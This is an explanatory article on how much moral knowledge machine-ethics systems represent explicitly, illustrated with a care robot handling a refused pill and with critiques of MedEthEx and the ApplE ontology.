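# How much to represent in machine ethics: explicit knowledge, ontologies and approaches that need little of either

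## What it means for a machine to represent a moral question

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build systems whose judgments or actions take moral considerations into account. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish developing ethics for machines from developing ethics for the people who use them. Machine ethics covers whether a care robot ought to tell a nurse that a patient has skipped her medicine, but not whether the hospital ought to buy the robot, which is a matter for its managers. The field draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and in roughly two decades it has produced advisers for doctors and engineers, small robots that intercept a stand-in for a human before it reaches a hole in the floor, and models that judge everyday situations described in a sentence or two.

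Anyone who builds such a system has to decide how much of the moral question to write down for it. They can set out cases, principles and reasons in a structured form that a program can reason over, or write down very little and rely on a simple calculation or a model trained on examples. Detailed descriptions let people inspect the reasoning and sometimes prove things about it, but they take skilled labour to write and can fail sharply on situations slightly outside those their writers had in mind. A trained model will answer almost anything, but it may give no reason that anyone can check.

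### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Engineers design a cash machine to hand over the right amount of money, check the customer's balance and cap daily withdrawals, but they don't give it any notion of honesty. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, calls it an implicit ethical agent because the ethical considerations lie in its design. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation and work out what ought to happen, even when principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot that distributes relief after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, compare this kind of agent to a chess program, which represents the board and uses that representation to compute its next move. An explicit ethical agent would represent duties, harms and the people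 they affect, and use that representation to compute what to do.

Moor's scheme also has a weakest and a strongest category. The weakest includes anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that makes its owner punctual. The strongest is the full ethical agent, which has consciousness and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor uses "explicit" to describe what an agent can do with an ethical question, whether or not anyone has written its moral knowledge down. An explicit agent might get its ethics from a large hand-written program, a trained neural network or a genetic algorithm. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, also concedes that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only by degree, and requires only that an explicit agent have general principles or "act as if it had" them. On that reading,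 a chatbot that talks sensibly through a dilemma could count as explicit even if nobody had written a single moral rule for it. Someone who has to build or assess a system therefore also needs to ask how much moral knowledge people have written down, and in what form.

### Facts, rules and ontologies

Knowledge representation is the practice of writing facts and rules in a structured form that a program can reason over. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) define it similarly in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* and add that it emphasizes improving the data, not just the algorithm. For example, the data might record that Ana has told her doctor, Lee, her diagnosis in confidence, that her employer has asked Lee for it, and that Ana refuses to let the employer have it.

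```
confided(ana, lee, diagnosis)
asks_for(employer, lee, diagnosis)
refuses(ana, employer, diagnosis)

IF   confided(P, D, I) AND asks_for(Q, D, I) AND refuses(P, Q, I)
THEN must_withhold(D, Q, I)
```

The first three lines are facts and the last two make up one rule. The capital letters stand for any person or piece of information. The program looks for values that make all three conditions true at once. It finds Ana for P, Lee for D, the employer for Q and the diagnosis for I, then adds the fact `must_withhold(lee, employer, diagnosis)`. If someone asks why, it can list the rule and the three facts it used.

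The program does not use the meanings of the English words. Renaming `confided` to `p17` throughout would change neither its conclusion nor the steps it takes to get there, so whatever the rule captures about confidentiality lies in how it connects one statement to another. Without the third line, the program no longer concludes that Lee must withhold the diagnosis, but that does not mean Lee may disclose it. The designer has to make a moral choice about whether the absence of a prohibition counts as permission.

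Now suppose that Ana drives a school bus and that the diagnosis is epilepsy. Under the rule, Lee should still keep quiet, because none of the three facts concerns passengers. The designer needs to add more facts and at least one more rule, and to make the first conclusion defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but the program can withdraw it when further facts come in. Ana's situation and Lee's options together form a case, which also carries a verdict once an ethicist has settled what Lee should do. The duty of confidentiality behind the rule is a principle, a general statement about what people should do. The danger to the children is a reason, a fact that counts for or against an option with some weight. Before the program could run, a person had to look at a messy situation and choose which facts to enter. This step, called input encoding, is easy to overlook because it takes place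 outside the program.

An ontology adds a layer above the facts and rules. In computing, it is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations between them and the constraints on both. (In philosophy, the word means the study of what exists.) For Ana's case, it might contain the classes Person, Physician, Organisation and HealthInformation, with Diagnosis and GeneticTestResult as subclasses of HealthInformation. It would define `refuses` as a relation between a person, a would-be recipient and a piece of information. It might add the constraint that only the person the information is about can refuse.

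With that in place, a single rule about health information covers both genetic test results and diagnoses. A checking program can also reject an entry in which the employer refuses on Ana's behalf. Two hospitals that adopt the same ontology can exchange cases with some confidence that `refuses` means the same in both. But the constraint also settles a question that deserved some thought, because it would prevent Ana's parents from refusing for her if she were a child.

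### A scale of hand-written detail

A representation has a coarse grain if it makes few distinctions and a fine grain if it makes many. An ontology that separates refusal from silence, and a patient's own refusal from a guardian's, has a finer grain than a program that records only whether a disclosure would make Ana unhappy.

Systems at the coarse end need few hand-written moral distinctions, because they reach their answers mostly through a simple calculation or a learned model. "Low-reliance approach" is a convenient description of them, not an established name. The people who build them would more likely say that they work on utilitarian calculation, supervised learning or language models. Every system still depends on some human judgment. A program that only adds up numbers depends on somebody's decision about which numbers matter, and a model that learns from examples depends on the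 labels that people gave them.

The scale measures the moral distinctions that people wrote by hand. It does not measure how much a system knows or its authoring effort, meaning the human work of writing, checking and updating what the system is given. A large network may have picked up a great many moral distinctions from its training text, and some writers count its parameters as a form of knowledge representation, but no one wrote those distinctions and no one can readily read them from the parameters. A team that marks a hundred thousand stories "acceptable" or "unacceptable" has put in an enormous authoring effort but has drawn only one distinction.

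### Why this is not the top-down and bottom-up division

Researchers usually classify machine ethics systems another way, using a scheme that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach proposed in 2005. Top-down systems start from an ethical theory or a set of rules that people already hold. Bottom-up systems learn from examples, much as a young child learns what is acceptable without hearing a theory. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches.

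Whether a program works top-down or bottom-up does not determine how much hand-written detail it needs. Of two programs from the circle of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, the one that learns from examples needs the richer description. MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers, learns how to balance its duties from examples, but a biomedical ethicist first has to encode each example with the right answer and an estimate of how strongly every option satisfies or violates each duty. Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, learns nothing. It applies a theory from the top down, and the user enters only a few rough numbers for the pleasure or displeasure that each option would bring to each person affected.

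Researchers also disagree about which programs are top-down and which are bottom-up. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO are two older programs that compare a new dilemma with another case or retrieve relevant past cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify both as top-down. Zhong and colleagues classify them as bottom-up because they work from examples, but admit that such sorting is partly subjective. Both programs depend on cases that people encoded in detail, so it is much easier to agree on their place on the scale of hand-written detail.

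### What researchers have built

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues is the best overview of the field's first two decades. They searched eight databases for work on implementing machine ethics, followed up related papers by hand, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 systems. Most are top-down, and a little under a quarter are hybrids. Logical reasoning is the most common technology.

Only three of the 48 carry the tag "knowledge representation and ontologies". MedEthEx combines it with inductive logic, which learns rules from examples. MoralMD, a program that chooses between options in moral dilemmas, combines it with rules and comparison of cases, and a framework for ethical judgment among several agents combines it with rules. Three is probably an undercount, because the surveyors describe SIROCCO as based on an engineering ethics ontology but tag it only as case-based reasoning.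 Every system that reasons in logic also needs someone to write its facts or rules, whatever its tag. Hand-written knowledge is therefore widespread in the early field, but a separately built ontology that defines the concepts is rare.

About 10% of the papers rely on learning alone. This share partly reflects the selection, since the surveyors considered only explicit ethical theories and papers that focus mainly on ethical behaviour. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, note that reviews of work before 2020 also tend to leave out agents that learn from rewards and punishments, because most of that research is more recent.

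Nearly 35% of the systems explain their output, which is low for a field that uses logic so often. A program that applies rules already contains the material for an explanation, as Ana's case showed, but someone still has to build the part that presents it to a user.

Only 27% of the systems process their input automatically. In the rest, a person must first turn the situation into logical statements, numbers or structured sentences. Much of the moral perception in these systems is therefore human. If the user doesn't notice that a patient is frightened, the program can't take the patient's fear into account.

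The systems were poorly evaluated. Over half of the papers offer no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios or a remark that the results look reasonable. The rest divide about equally between tests, which compare the output with the views of experts or laypeople or with the law, and formal proofs that a system meets its specification. The surveyors also found no shared benchmarks. Almost nothing compares finely described systems from this period with coarse ones on the same cases, so there is little evidence about which judged better.

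These figures involve some judgment. The surveyors asked the systems' authors to check the classifications. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes, most of them minor, and the surveyors altered six entries across four papers.

The newest systems in the survey date from 2018, before researchers commonly put moral questions to large language models. Zhong and colleagues cover much of what came next, up to about 2024. The largest addition is text datasets. Scruples contains 32,000 real-life situations, and Moral Stories contains 12,000 short narratives by crowd workers. A third, ETHICS, covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuition, and excludes scenarios on which its workers disagreed too often. In 2021 a team trained a model called Delphi on a large compilation of such data to answer free-form moral questions. Work on reinforcement learning, which trains systems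 through rewards and punishments, also grew, and researchers began to use the text datasets as benchmarks for language models.

These developments have shifted the field towards systems with few hand-written moral distinctions, and have also changed how researchers evaluate their systems. Nearly half of the top-down papers that Zhong and colleagues examined include no evaluation, whereas most of the bottom-up papers include one. This is partly because researchers who collect labelled examples to train a model can hold some back as a test. A high score on such a test means that the model agrees with the people who labelled the examples, who for most of these datasets were English speakers from English-speaking countries.

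## Choosing how much detail to represent

A robot in a care home reminds Ben, a resident, to take his evening blood-pressure pill, and he refuses. The robot can accept the refusal or notify Dana, the nurse on duty. Its designer has to decide how much information about this situation to give the program.

### One refusal in four forms

The designer could store a sentence, such as "Ben refused his 8 p.m. blood-pressure pill." Anyone can write such a sentence, but a program can't apply a rule to it until a person or a language model has worked out what it implies.

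The designer could instead give each option one utility number for how good its results would be overall, such as 6 for accepting and 5 for notifying. The program picks the option with the larger number, so it accepts.

A finer method scores each option on several duties. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a scale from -2 to +2 that they used for MedEthEx in cases where a patient has rejected a treatment. On that scale, Ben's refusal might look like this:

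| Option | Respect for autonomy | Avoiding harm | Giving benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +2 | -1 | -1 |
| Notify | -1 | +1 | +1 |

The +2 means that the robot does as Ben wishes and that his decision is fully autonomous. The -1 beside it in the lower row means that the robot doesn't give way immediately. Accepting scores -1 on harm because it will probably lead to some preventable harm, and -1 on benefit because notifying would probably have improved Ben's life somewhat.

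What the robot should do depends on how the designer combines these scores. If the designer adds them up, notifying Dana scores 1 and accepting Ben's refusal scores 0, so the robot should notify her. MedEthEx instead uses a principle it learned from ethicists' verdicts, which is to challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. If notifying Dana counts as a challenge, this principle means the robot should accept Ben's refusal, because his decision is fully autonomous.

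The most detailed of the four descriptions uses typed facts. Each slot in a statement takes only one kind of thing, such as a person, a role, a belief, an intention, a cause or a time.

```
role(ben, patient)
role(dana, nurse)
refuses(ben, pill, 20:00)
believes(ben, causes(pill, dizziness))
intends(ben, avoid(dizziness))
causes(pill, dizziness)
causes(missed_dose, higher_stroke_risk)
```

Ben's belief is true here, since the pill does make him dizzy. The typed facts contain far more information than the scores but yield no verdict until someone adds rules.

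### Adding a false belief

Now suppose that Ben refuses for another reason. A neighbour has told him that the pill destroys people's memory, which it doesn't.

| Form | What the designer changes | What a program can find there |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Adds "because he wrongly thinks it destroys memory" | Nothing, until someone or something reads the text |
| Utility numbers | Lowers accepting from 6 to 4 | Accepting is now worse than notifying |
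| Duty scores | Lowers autonomy for accepting from +2 to +1 | The refusal is less than fully autonomous |
| Typed facts | Adds three statements | What Ben believes, that it is false, and that his refusal rests on it |

The third new statement is easy to forget. Ben might believe the rumour but be refusing because of the dizziness. If so, correcting him about his memory would not change his mind.

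The duty scores lead to a good verdict, since under the MedEthEx principle the drop from +2 to +1 is enough to switch the robot from accepting to notifying. But the score doesn't record the false belief that lowered it, and many other things could lower it in the same way. Anderson and colleagues give +1 to accepting the refusal of a patient who has heard untrue rumours that a drug is unsafe. They give the same score when a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is free of it, and when a man turns down simple surgery on a disfiguring growth because, his doctor believes, he is depressed. A good nurse would correct the rumour, but would hardly treat depression by giving the patient information. MedEthEx's interface asks users about the case, but it turns their answers into scores, and the decision principle uses only the scores.

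### The cost of a finer grain

With five levels per duty, the difference between two options on one duty can take nine values, from -4 to +4. With three duties, there are 9^3 = 729 combinations of differences. Adding a fourth duty, perhaps to protect Ben's privacy, raises the number to 6,561, and six duties give 9^6 = 531,441. An ethicist who spent one minute on each of those combinations would need more than 1,100 eight-hour days.

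Nobody has to judge every combination individually. The dilemma that MedEthEx handles has only 18 possible cases. Accepting can score only +1 or +2 on autonomy, and in the published examples the two options' scores for harm and for benefit mirror each other. That leaves two possibilities for autonomy and three each for harm and benefit, or 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. A principle can also cover many combinations at once, but someone still has to check that it gives acceptable answers across all of them, which gets harder as the number of duties grows.

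Typed facts multiply faster, since twenty independent yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations and a relation such as `trusts` needs a separate entry for every pair of people. They also require information the robot may be unable to get. It can hear Ben say no, but not what he believes unless he tells it. The designer then has to decide what an empty `believes` slot means. If the program takes it to mean that Ben has no false beliefs, it will accept his refusal as confidently as if he had explained himself.

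### Verdicts that turn on detail

One argument for representing more detail despite these drawbacks is that some moral verdicts depend on more than outcomes. Tolmeijer and colleagues imagine John, who wants to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but is so badly informed that he tells her the right way by mistake. A Kantian would call his action wrong, even though it helped her. A program that records only the outcome can't distinguish his action from that of someone who meant to help.

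An agent's history can matter in the same way. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, models the fable of the ant who works all summer and the grasshopper who plays, then begs for food in winter. Each state in his model records whether an agent is alive, how much food it has and which season it is. He asks whether the ant may refuse, given that the grasshopper caused its own hunger. Only idleness leads to hunger in this model, so the state doesn't need to include the cause. If the model also had a farmer who lost the harvest to a flood, the same three values would describe the farmer and the grasshopper, and the state would need to include the cause to tell them apart.

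The duty scores also don't distinguish causing harm from allowing it. In the MedEthEx scheme, a doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic gets -2 for harm, because accepting it will likely cause severe harm that could have been prevented. A doctor who gives a patient the wrong drug would get the same -2. Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, but a program can't weigh that difference if both get the same score. Roles matter as well. Telling Dana about the missed dose might prevent as much harm as telling Ben's daughter, but Dana is Ben's nurse and his daughter may have no right to know.

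A designer can answer that the robot doesn't need to reason about any of this. Bench-Capon sets aside the machine's mental states and motives, asks only that it behave acceptably, and lets the designer choose the utility function or the rules. This is sensible in John's case, because nobody needs the robot to have a good will. It helps less in Ben's case, because his beliefs affect whether his refusal deserves respect. The robot therefore needs some way to take those beliefs into account, even if the program doesn't represent the robot's own motives.

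The other argument for detail is that it lets a robot explain itself better. Anderson and Anderson, writing in Scientific American, say an advantage of explicit principles is that a robot can cite them when asked to justify its behaviour. However, a robot can cite only the information it has. From the duty scores, it can tell Dana that Ben's refusal was not fully autonomous and that skipping the pill may harm him. From the typed facts, it can tell her that he thinks the pill destroys memory, which she can then discuss with him. A language model given only the scores could write a fluent explanation that mentions a false belief, but the belief would be a guess.

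### Reasons that change direction

Some philosophers doubt that any amount of detail would be enough. Moral particularists deny that morality is best understood through principles. Berker explains in *Particular Reasons* that their objection would apply whether the list had seven principles, twenty-seven or even 207.

Their main argument is holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Jonathan Dancy has done the most to defend this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. Humour is often a reason to make a remark. But if the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, because the offence defeats that reason rather than just outweighing it. A receptive audience enables the humour to be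 a reason, and an unduly sombre mood can make it a stronger one.

In the care home, the fact that Dana would learn of the missed dose is normally a reason to notify her. If Ben has lodged a complaint that she bullies him about his pills, the same fact may count against notifying her. A rule that always treats this fact as a reason to notify her, or always as a reason not to, will be wrong in one of the two cases.

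MedEthEx's principle assumes that each duty always counts in the same direction. It sets minimum values for the differences between two options' scores, so a higher score on any duty can never make an option less preferable. Dancy's argument is a weaker objection to this than it seems, because a score for benefit is already a moral judgment, and the person who entered it could take the bullying into account. Some philosophers sympathetic to particularism accept that an action's being just always counts in its favour, but deny that any plain fact always counts the same way. Dancy rejects even the claim about justice. On the more moderate view, the coarse scores are safer than the typed facts because the human coder has dealt with the context before the program starts.

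Defenders of principles reply that holism, even if true, doesn't rule out principles. Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that the ways in which context changes a reason might themselves follow a pattern that someone could write down. Kant arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action when its pursuit is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. This principle allows the same fact to matter in one case and not in another. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". That objection is serious for a moral theory but weaker for a care robot, because the robot's designer needs a pattern that holds in the home and doesn't need to know why it holds. To use such a pattern, however, the designer has to represent the defeaters and enablers as well as the reasons, which requires still more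 detail.

One could also include the context in the reason, making it "Dana would learn of the missed dose, and she is on duty, and Ben has made no complaint about her, and so on." Such a reason would never change direction, but it would seldom occur twice, so a program would have few earlier cases to match it with.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berker takes particularists to hold that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a situation to a verdict. He argues that this leaves them without a clear idea of what it means for something to count in favour of an action, though other philosophers dispute his argument. Any program that works from a list of reasons is such a formula, so if particularists are right, no such program can match good moral judgment in every situation. One might still match it across the refusals that a single robot meets.

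### Defaults and Ross's duties

Generalisations that hold by default are a middle option between fixed principles and no principles. Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat "lying is wrong" as true under normal conditions, which don't hold in a game where bluffing is part of the fun. Richard Holton adds an unstated clause to the principle, so that it becomes "if an action is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong". The clause means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts at hand.

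Programmers can write both ideas as defeasible rules. The robot concludes by default that it should accept a refusal, and withdraws that conclusion if it receives information that the refusal rests on a false belief. But Holton's clause depends on what the facts are, and the program can check only the facts it has been given. If nobody has entered the rumour, the default will stand. Lance and Little's version requires someone to specify which conditions are normal in a care home at night.

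Defaults also don't settle which facts to represent. If any fact could be a reason in a suitable context, a designer has no basis for recording Ben's pain but not the colour of his slippers. Some particularists answer that pain is a reason by default and slipper colour is not. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge argue that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to help. Designers still choose to record pain, and they rely on the kind of general moral knowledge that particularists distrust when they do.

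The British philosopher W. D. Ross offered a compromise in 1930. He listed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross thus accepted general principles about which considerations matter, but no exceptionless principle about what to do overall. MedEthEx also uses prima facie duties, but only three. Doing good and avoiding harm are on Ross's list, and respect for autonomy comes from a later set of principles for medicine.

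Separate duties are better than a single number because they keep harm and benefit apart. Anderson and colleagues note that a plain sum of happiness could permit killing one person to save five, whereas Ross held that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But Ross tells people to use their intuition when duties conflict, and Anderson and colleagues object that this lets anyone justify whatever they feel like doing by calling the convenient duty the most important. A program has no intuition, so someone must supply weights or a principle, or have the program learn them from examples. Using the full list is also difficult because scores on all seven duties would allow nearly 4.8 million combinations of differences between two options.

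### Words that leave room for judgment

Even if everyone agrees on principles such as respecting a refusal, the robot must still decide what counts as a refusal. Ben might say "maybe later", turn his head away, or take the pill and spit it out when the robot leaves. The word "refusal" is open-textured, meaning that its definition doesn't settle how it applies to new facts.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the idea famous with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought every rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by doubtful ones, while his opponent Lon Fuller held that a rule's language could never settle any case by itself. If Hart is right, a program can at least handle the core cases from the rule's wording,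 but on Fuller's view it would need to know the rule's purpose even when a case looks easy.

Splitting a vague term into more specific ones can add information without removing the vagueness. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous if it rests on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. A designer could replace the single autonomy score with separate facts about understanding, outside pressure and inner constraints. These would be more informative, but all three would still depend on what counts as sufficient. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that nobody can break down legal terms such as "reasonable" into well-defined factors.

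Users often have to interpret vague terms themselves. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, describe a program that expressed the British Nationality Act as logical definitions and treated every condition as either true or false. Systems of this kind handle "showed good cause for a late claim" the same way as "aged over 65", and the user has to decide whether each applies. Even if the proof that follows is flawless, two users who disagree about good cause will get different answers.

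Bench-Capon and Visser also review ways to represent some of the doubt in the system. A designer can write one set of conditions for when a concept applies and another for when it doesn't, and have the program draw no conclusion in cases that meet neither. The care robot might treat two clear noes as a refusal and a swallowed pill as consent, but ask Ben what he means by "maybe later". Alternatively, the rules can give reasons for and against applying the concept, with a separate relation recording which reasons outweigh others. Some versions let several weak reasons together defeat a strong one. These are again defeasible rules, and they work well when the designer has foreseen the conflict and can say which side should win. Otherwise the program can only present both arguments and leave the choice to a person.

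*Closing the Loop* (2026) replies more optimistically that much legal practice is determinate once people have settled the facts and how closely they resemble those of earlier cases. The same is probably true of many refusals in a care home, but settling the facts is input encoding, which is where the doubt about "maybe later" arises. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) concludes that rules in ordinary language can never fully specify what someone should do, and recommends illustrating rules with examples so that people can respond to both. Bruce McLaren, who built Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, had earlier similarly defined engineering principles partly by the cases in which ethicists had applied them.

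The designer could avoid all this by keeping the sentence and letting a language model read it. The model will handle "maybe later" far better than a hand-written rule, but its output may not show that there was anything to decide. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when a model meets a term with several legitimate readings and settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. "Harmful", for instance, might mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each of those is also vague. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts" instead of having people review each one. People and institutions settle ambiguous words too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that institutions usually do so through procedures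 that others can trace and appeal against. Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that a model must often choose one reading to be useful. In Ben's case, the designer could ask the model to report that his answer was unclear before it offers a verdict.

### When to add a distinction

Designers can choose how much detail to represent by looking for pairs of cases that the robot should treat differently but that have the same encoding. If the program receives only the fact that Ben said no, it can't distinguish his refusal because of dizziness from his refusal because of the rumour. Scoring autonomy as +2 in one case and +1 in the other separates them. But a refusal based on a rumour and one caused by depression can still have identical scores. That may not matter if the robot only has to decide whether to notify Dana, because it should notify her in both cases. If it also has to tell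 her what is wrong, the designer needs to record the source of the problem, though not a full account of Ben's intentions.

This method finds only the pairs that somebody thinks of or that turn up in use. If Dancy is right, there will always be more pairs to find. A robot that handles one kind of refusal in one home will meet far fewer pairs than a general adviser, so its designer has a better chance of finding the ones that matter.

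## Building an ontology of ethical concepts

Suppose the care robot's designer decides to record the source of a mistaken refusal. One programmer stores the rumour about Ben's memory as `false_belief` and another stores it as `misinformed`. A rule that matches the first term will miss every case stored under the second. The programmers can avoid this by agreeing on an ontology before anyone enters a case.

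Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) describe in *ApplE* how they built an ontology of applied ethics. They set its scope, wrote a scenario and a list of questions, borrowed terms from existing ontologies, defined classes and relations, added constraints, and then checked and queried the result.

### Scope, scenario and questions

ApplE covers ethical theories and the circumstances of an action in any field, including medicine, business and the environment. Aijaz and colleagues chose this wide scope because they found that earlier ontologies mostly served single applications, or modelled theory or context without combining them. The care robot needs far less, so its designer could limit the scope to refused medicines, the people involved and what they know. This narrower scope also makes it easier to tell when the ontology is finished.

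The ApplE team adapted SAMOD, a method for building small ontologies in quick cycles. An applied ethicist outlined the classes, and engineers turned the outline into a small formal model that they extended step by step. SAMOD involves the expert only at the start, but the team brought the ethicist back for a second round to help model a scenario. This was sensible because an engineer can formalise a moral idea wrongly in ways that only an ethicist would notice.

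In the scenario, a doctor prescribes thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor wants to spare the patient repeated visits, but the amount breaks policy and the doctor doesn't fully understand how addictive the drug is. The patient becomes addicted. The scenario includes the verdict that the doctor was at fault despite the good intention.

The team then wrote competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. One is which principles the doctor violated, and the expected answer is responsibility and nonmaleficence (the duty not to harm). Another is which issues the philosophies of bioethics resolve, and the answer includes abortion, euthanasia and misdiagnosis.

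Competency questions also help with the problem of Ben's slippers. The question "Which refusals rest on a false belief?" requires classes for refusals and false beliefs and a relation between them. "Which nurse was on duty when Ben missed his dose?" requires roles and times. If no question concerns slippers, the ontology omits their colour. Someone still has to judge which questions matter, but a nurse or a relative can read and extend a list of questions in plain English more easily than a page of logic.

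### Classes, relations and borrowed terms

ApplE takes `Event` from schema.org, `Consequence` from an ontology of AI risks, the relation `doesAction` from an ontology about traffic, and `Agent` from FOAF, a vocabulary for describing people and organisations on the web. Borrowing saves work and lets a program combine ApplE's data with other data that uses the same terms. But each borrowed term keeps its original definition, so a designer who reuses `Agent` has to check that it covers everything that can act in a care home, including the robot.

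ApplE's classes form two modules. The applied ethics module contains theories such as consequentialism and deontology, along with principles, issues and domains. The event context module contains agents, their roles and intentions, their actions, and the consequences of those actions, each with a severity, a utility and a duration. Relations such as `upholdsPrinciple` join the modules by linking an action to a principle.

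The ontology is written in OWL, a standard language that builds on description logic, a family of logics for defining classes and reasoning about their members. Two of ApplE's axioms, or formal statements, look like this:

```
Action ⊑ ∃hasConsequence.Consequence
MorallyRightAction ⊑ ∃upholdsPrinciple.EthicalPrinciple
```

The symbol ⊑ means "every ... is", and ∃ means "at least one". Every action has at least one consequence, and every morally right action upholds at least one principle. The second axiom works in only one direction, so although the doctor's prescription upheld the principle of doing good, it doesn't follow that the prescription was right.

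Ben's refusals need only two definitions and a few facts. Here ≡ means "is exactly", ⊓ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

```
MistakenRefusal ≡ Refusal ⊓ ∃restsOn.FalseBelief
SoundRefusal    ≡ Refusal ⊓ ¬∃restsOn.FalseBelief

Refusal(monday)
madeBy(monday, ben)
restsOn(monday, rumour)
FalseBelief(rumour)

Refusal(tuesday)
madeBy(tuesday, ben)
```

A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from such statements. It infers `MistakenRefusal(monday)` from these, though nobody entered that statement. As with the rule about Ana's diagnosis, the program can list the statements it used, and the robot can pass that list on to Dana.

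### When a fact is missing

On Tuesday Ben refuses without giving a reason. Nothing in the file connects that refusal to a false belief. The reasoner infers neither `SoundRefusal(tuesday)` nor `MistakenRefusal(tuesday)`, because description logic makes the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown. Many databases make the closed-world assumption and treat a missing fact as false, so they would list Tuesday's refusal among those that rest on no false belief.

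Suppose Ben then explains that the pill makes him dizzy, and the designer records this as a true belief behind his refusal. The reasoner still can't classify the refusal as sound, because it may also rest on an unrecorded false belief. Someone has to state that the dizziness is Ben's only reason for refusing, and the robot's only evidence for that is Ben's word.

This caution suits Ben's case, but the robot still has to act on Tuesday evening, and a result of "unknown" doesn't specify what it should do. The designer has to add a policy for that result, such as asking Ben for his reason and notifying Dana if he doesn't give one.

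A single project can easily mix the two assumptions. One of ApplE's competency questions is which of the doctor's actions violate no principle. The query for it, written in the language SPARQL, returns actions with no recorded violation, so it assumes that every violation has been recorded. It correctly returns nothing for the OxyContin case. If someone added a second prescription and forgot to enter the principle it violated, the query would list that prescription as violating none, while a reasoner working on the same file would not conclude either way.

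### Constraints and consistency

Constraints can also have unexpected effects. Suppose the designer specifies that only residents make refusals, and somebody mistakenly enters Dana, a nurse, as the person who refused on Wednesday. The reasoner infers that Dana is a resident instead of reporting an error. To catch the mistake, the designer must add that nobody is both a nurse and a resident, which makes the facts contradict each other. But if a retired nurse later moves into the home and somebody records her profession, the reasoner will report a contradiction even though the facts about her are correct.

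A consistency check finds only contradictions of this kind. HermiT, a widely used reasoner, found ApplE consistent, but some of ApplE's published axioms differ from the English explanations beside them. Aijaz and colleagues explain one as meaning that an action may violate an ethical principle. The axiom, `EthicalPrinciple ⊑ ∃violatedBy.Action`, actually means that every principle is violated by at least one action, so a principle that everyone had always respected could not exist. Another axiom is meant to keep consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics from overlapping, but it rules out only something that belongs to all three. A theory could still count as both consequentialist and deontological. Neither mistake produces a contradiction, so no reasoner would flag it.

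### What ApplE's tests covered

Besides HermiT, the team used a scanner that looks for common design faults in ontologies, and it found none. The team also ran the competency questions, thirty of which appear in the published tables, and got the expected answers.

These tests are useful for finding missing relations and misplaced classes. They are less useful for assessing the ethics, because the same team wrote the questions, the ontology and the data. The query about the doctor's violations returns responsibility and nonmaleficence because the team had entered them. The team modelled two more scenarios, a Microsoft programme for hiring autistic people and deforestation in India's Western Ghats, but reports no test on cases that other people chose. It also didn't ask a second ethicist to encode the OxyContin case independently, which would have shown whether the classes are clear enough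 for two people to use in the same way. One of the team's quality measures is how widely people use an ontology. On this measure, the team says that ApplE is among the first of its kind and names no users.

### Weighing, exceptions and verdicts

ApplE's classes and relations don't determine whether the doctor acted wrongly. For that the team added a rule in SWRL, a language for attaching if-then rules to OWL ontologies. The rule gives each element a score and calculates

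severity × utility × duration + intention + violated principle + upheld principle.

If the total is below zero, the action is morally wrong. In an example with invented scores, the addiction has severity 3, utility -1 and duration 3, which multiply to -9. Adding 1 for the good intention, -2 for the violated principle and 2 for the upheld one gives -8, so the prescription is morally wrong.

The ontology doesn't supply the weights that the formula uses to balance considerations. Someone has to decide that an addiction scores 3, and that severity is multiplied by duration while intention is added. As published, the rule also scores each consequence separately and classifies an action as wrong if any total is negative. For example, an operation might save a patient's life but leave a small permanent scar, with severity 1, utility -1 and duration 3. If the other scores stay the same, the scar's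 total is -2, so the rule classifies the operation as wrong however much good it did. The rule also doesn't check that the intention belongs to the person who acted, so in a file with several doctors it could combine one doctor's action with another's intention.

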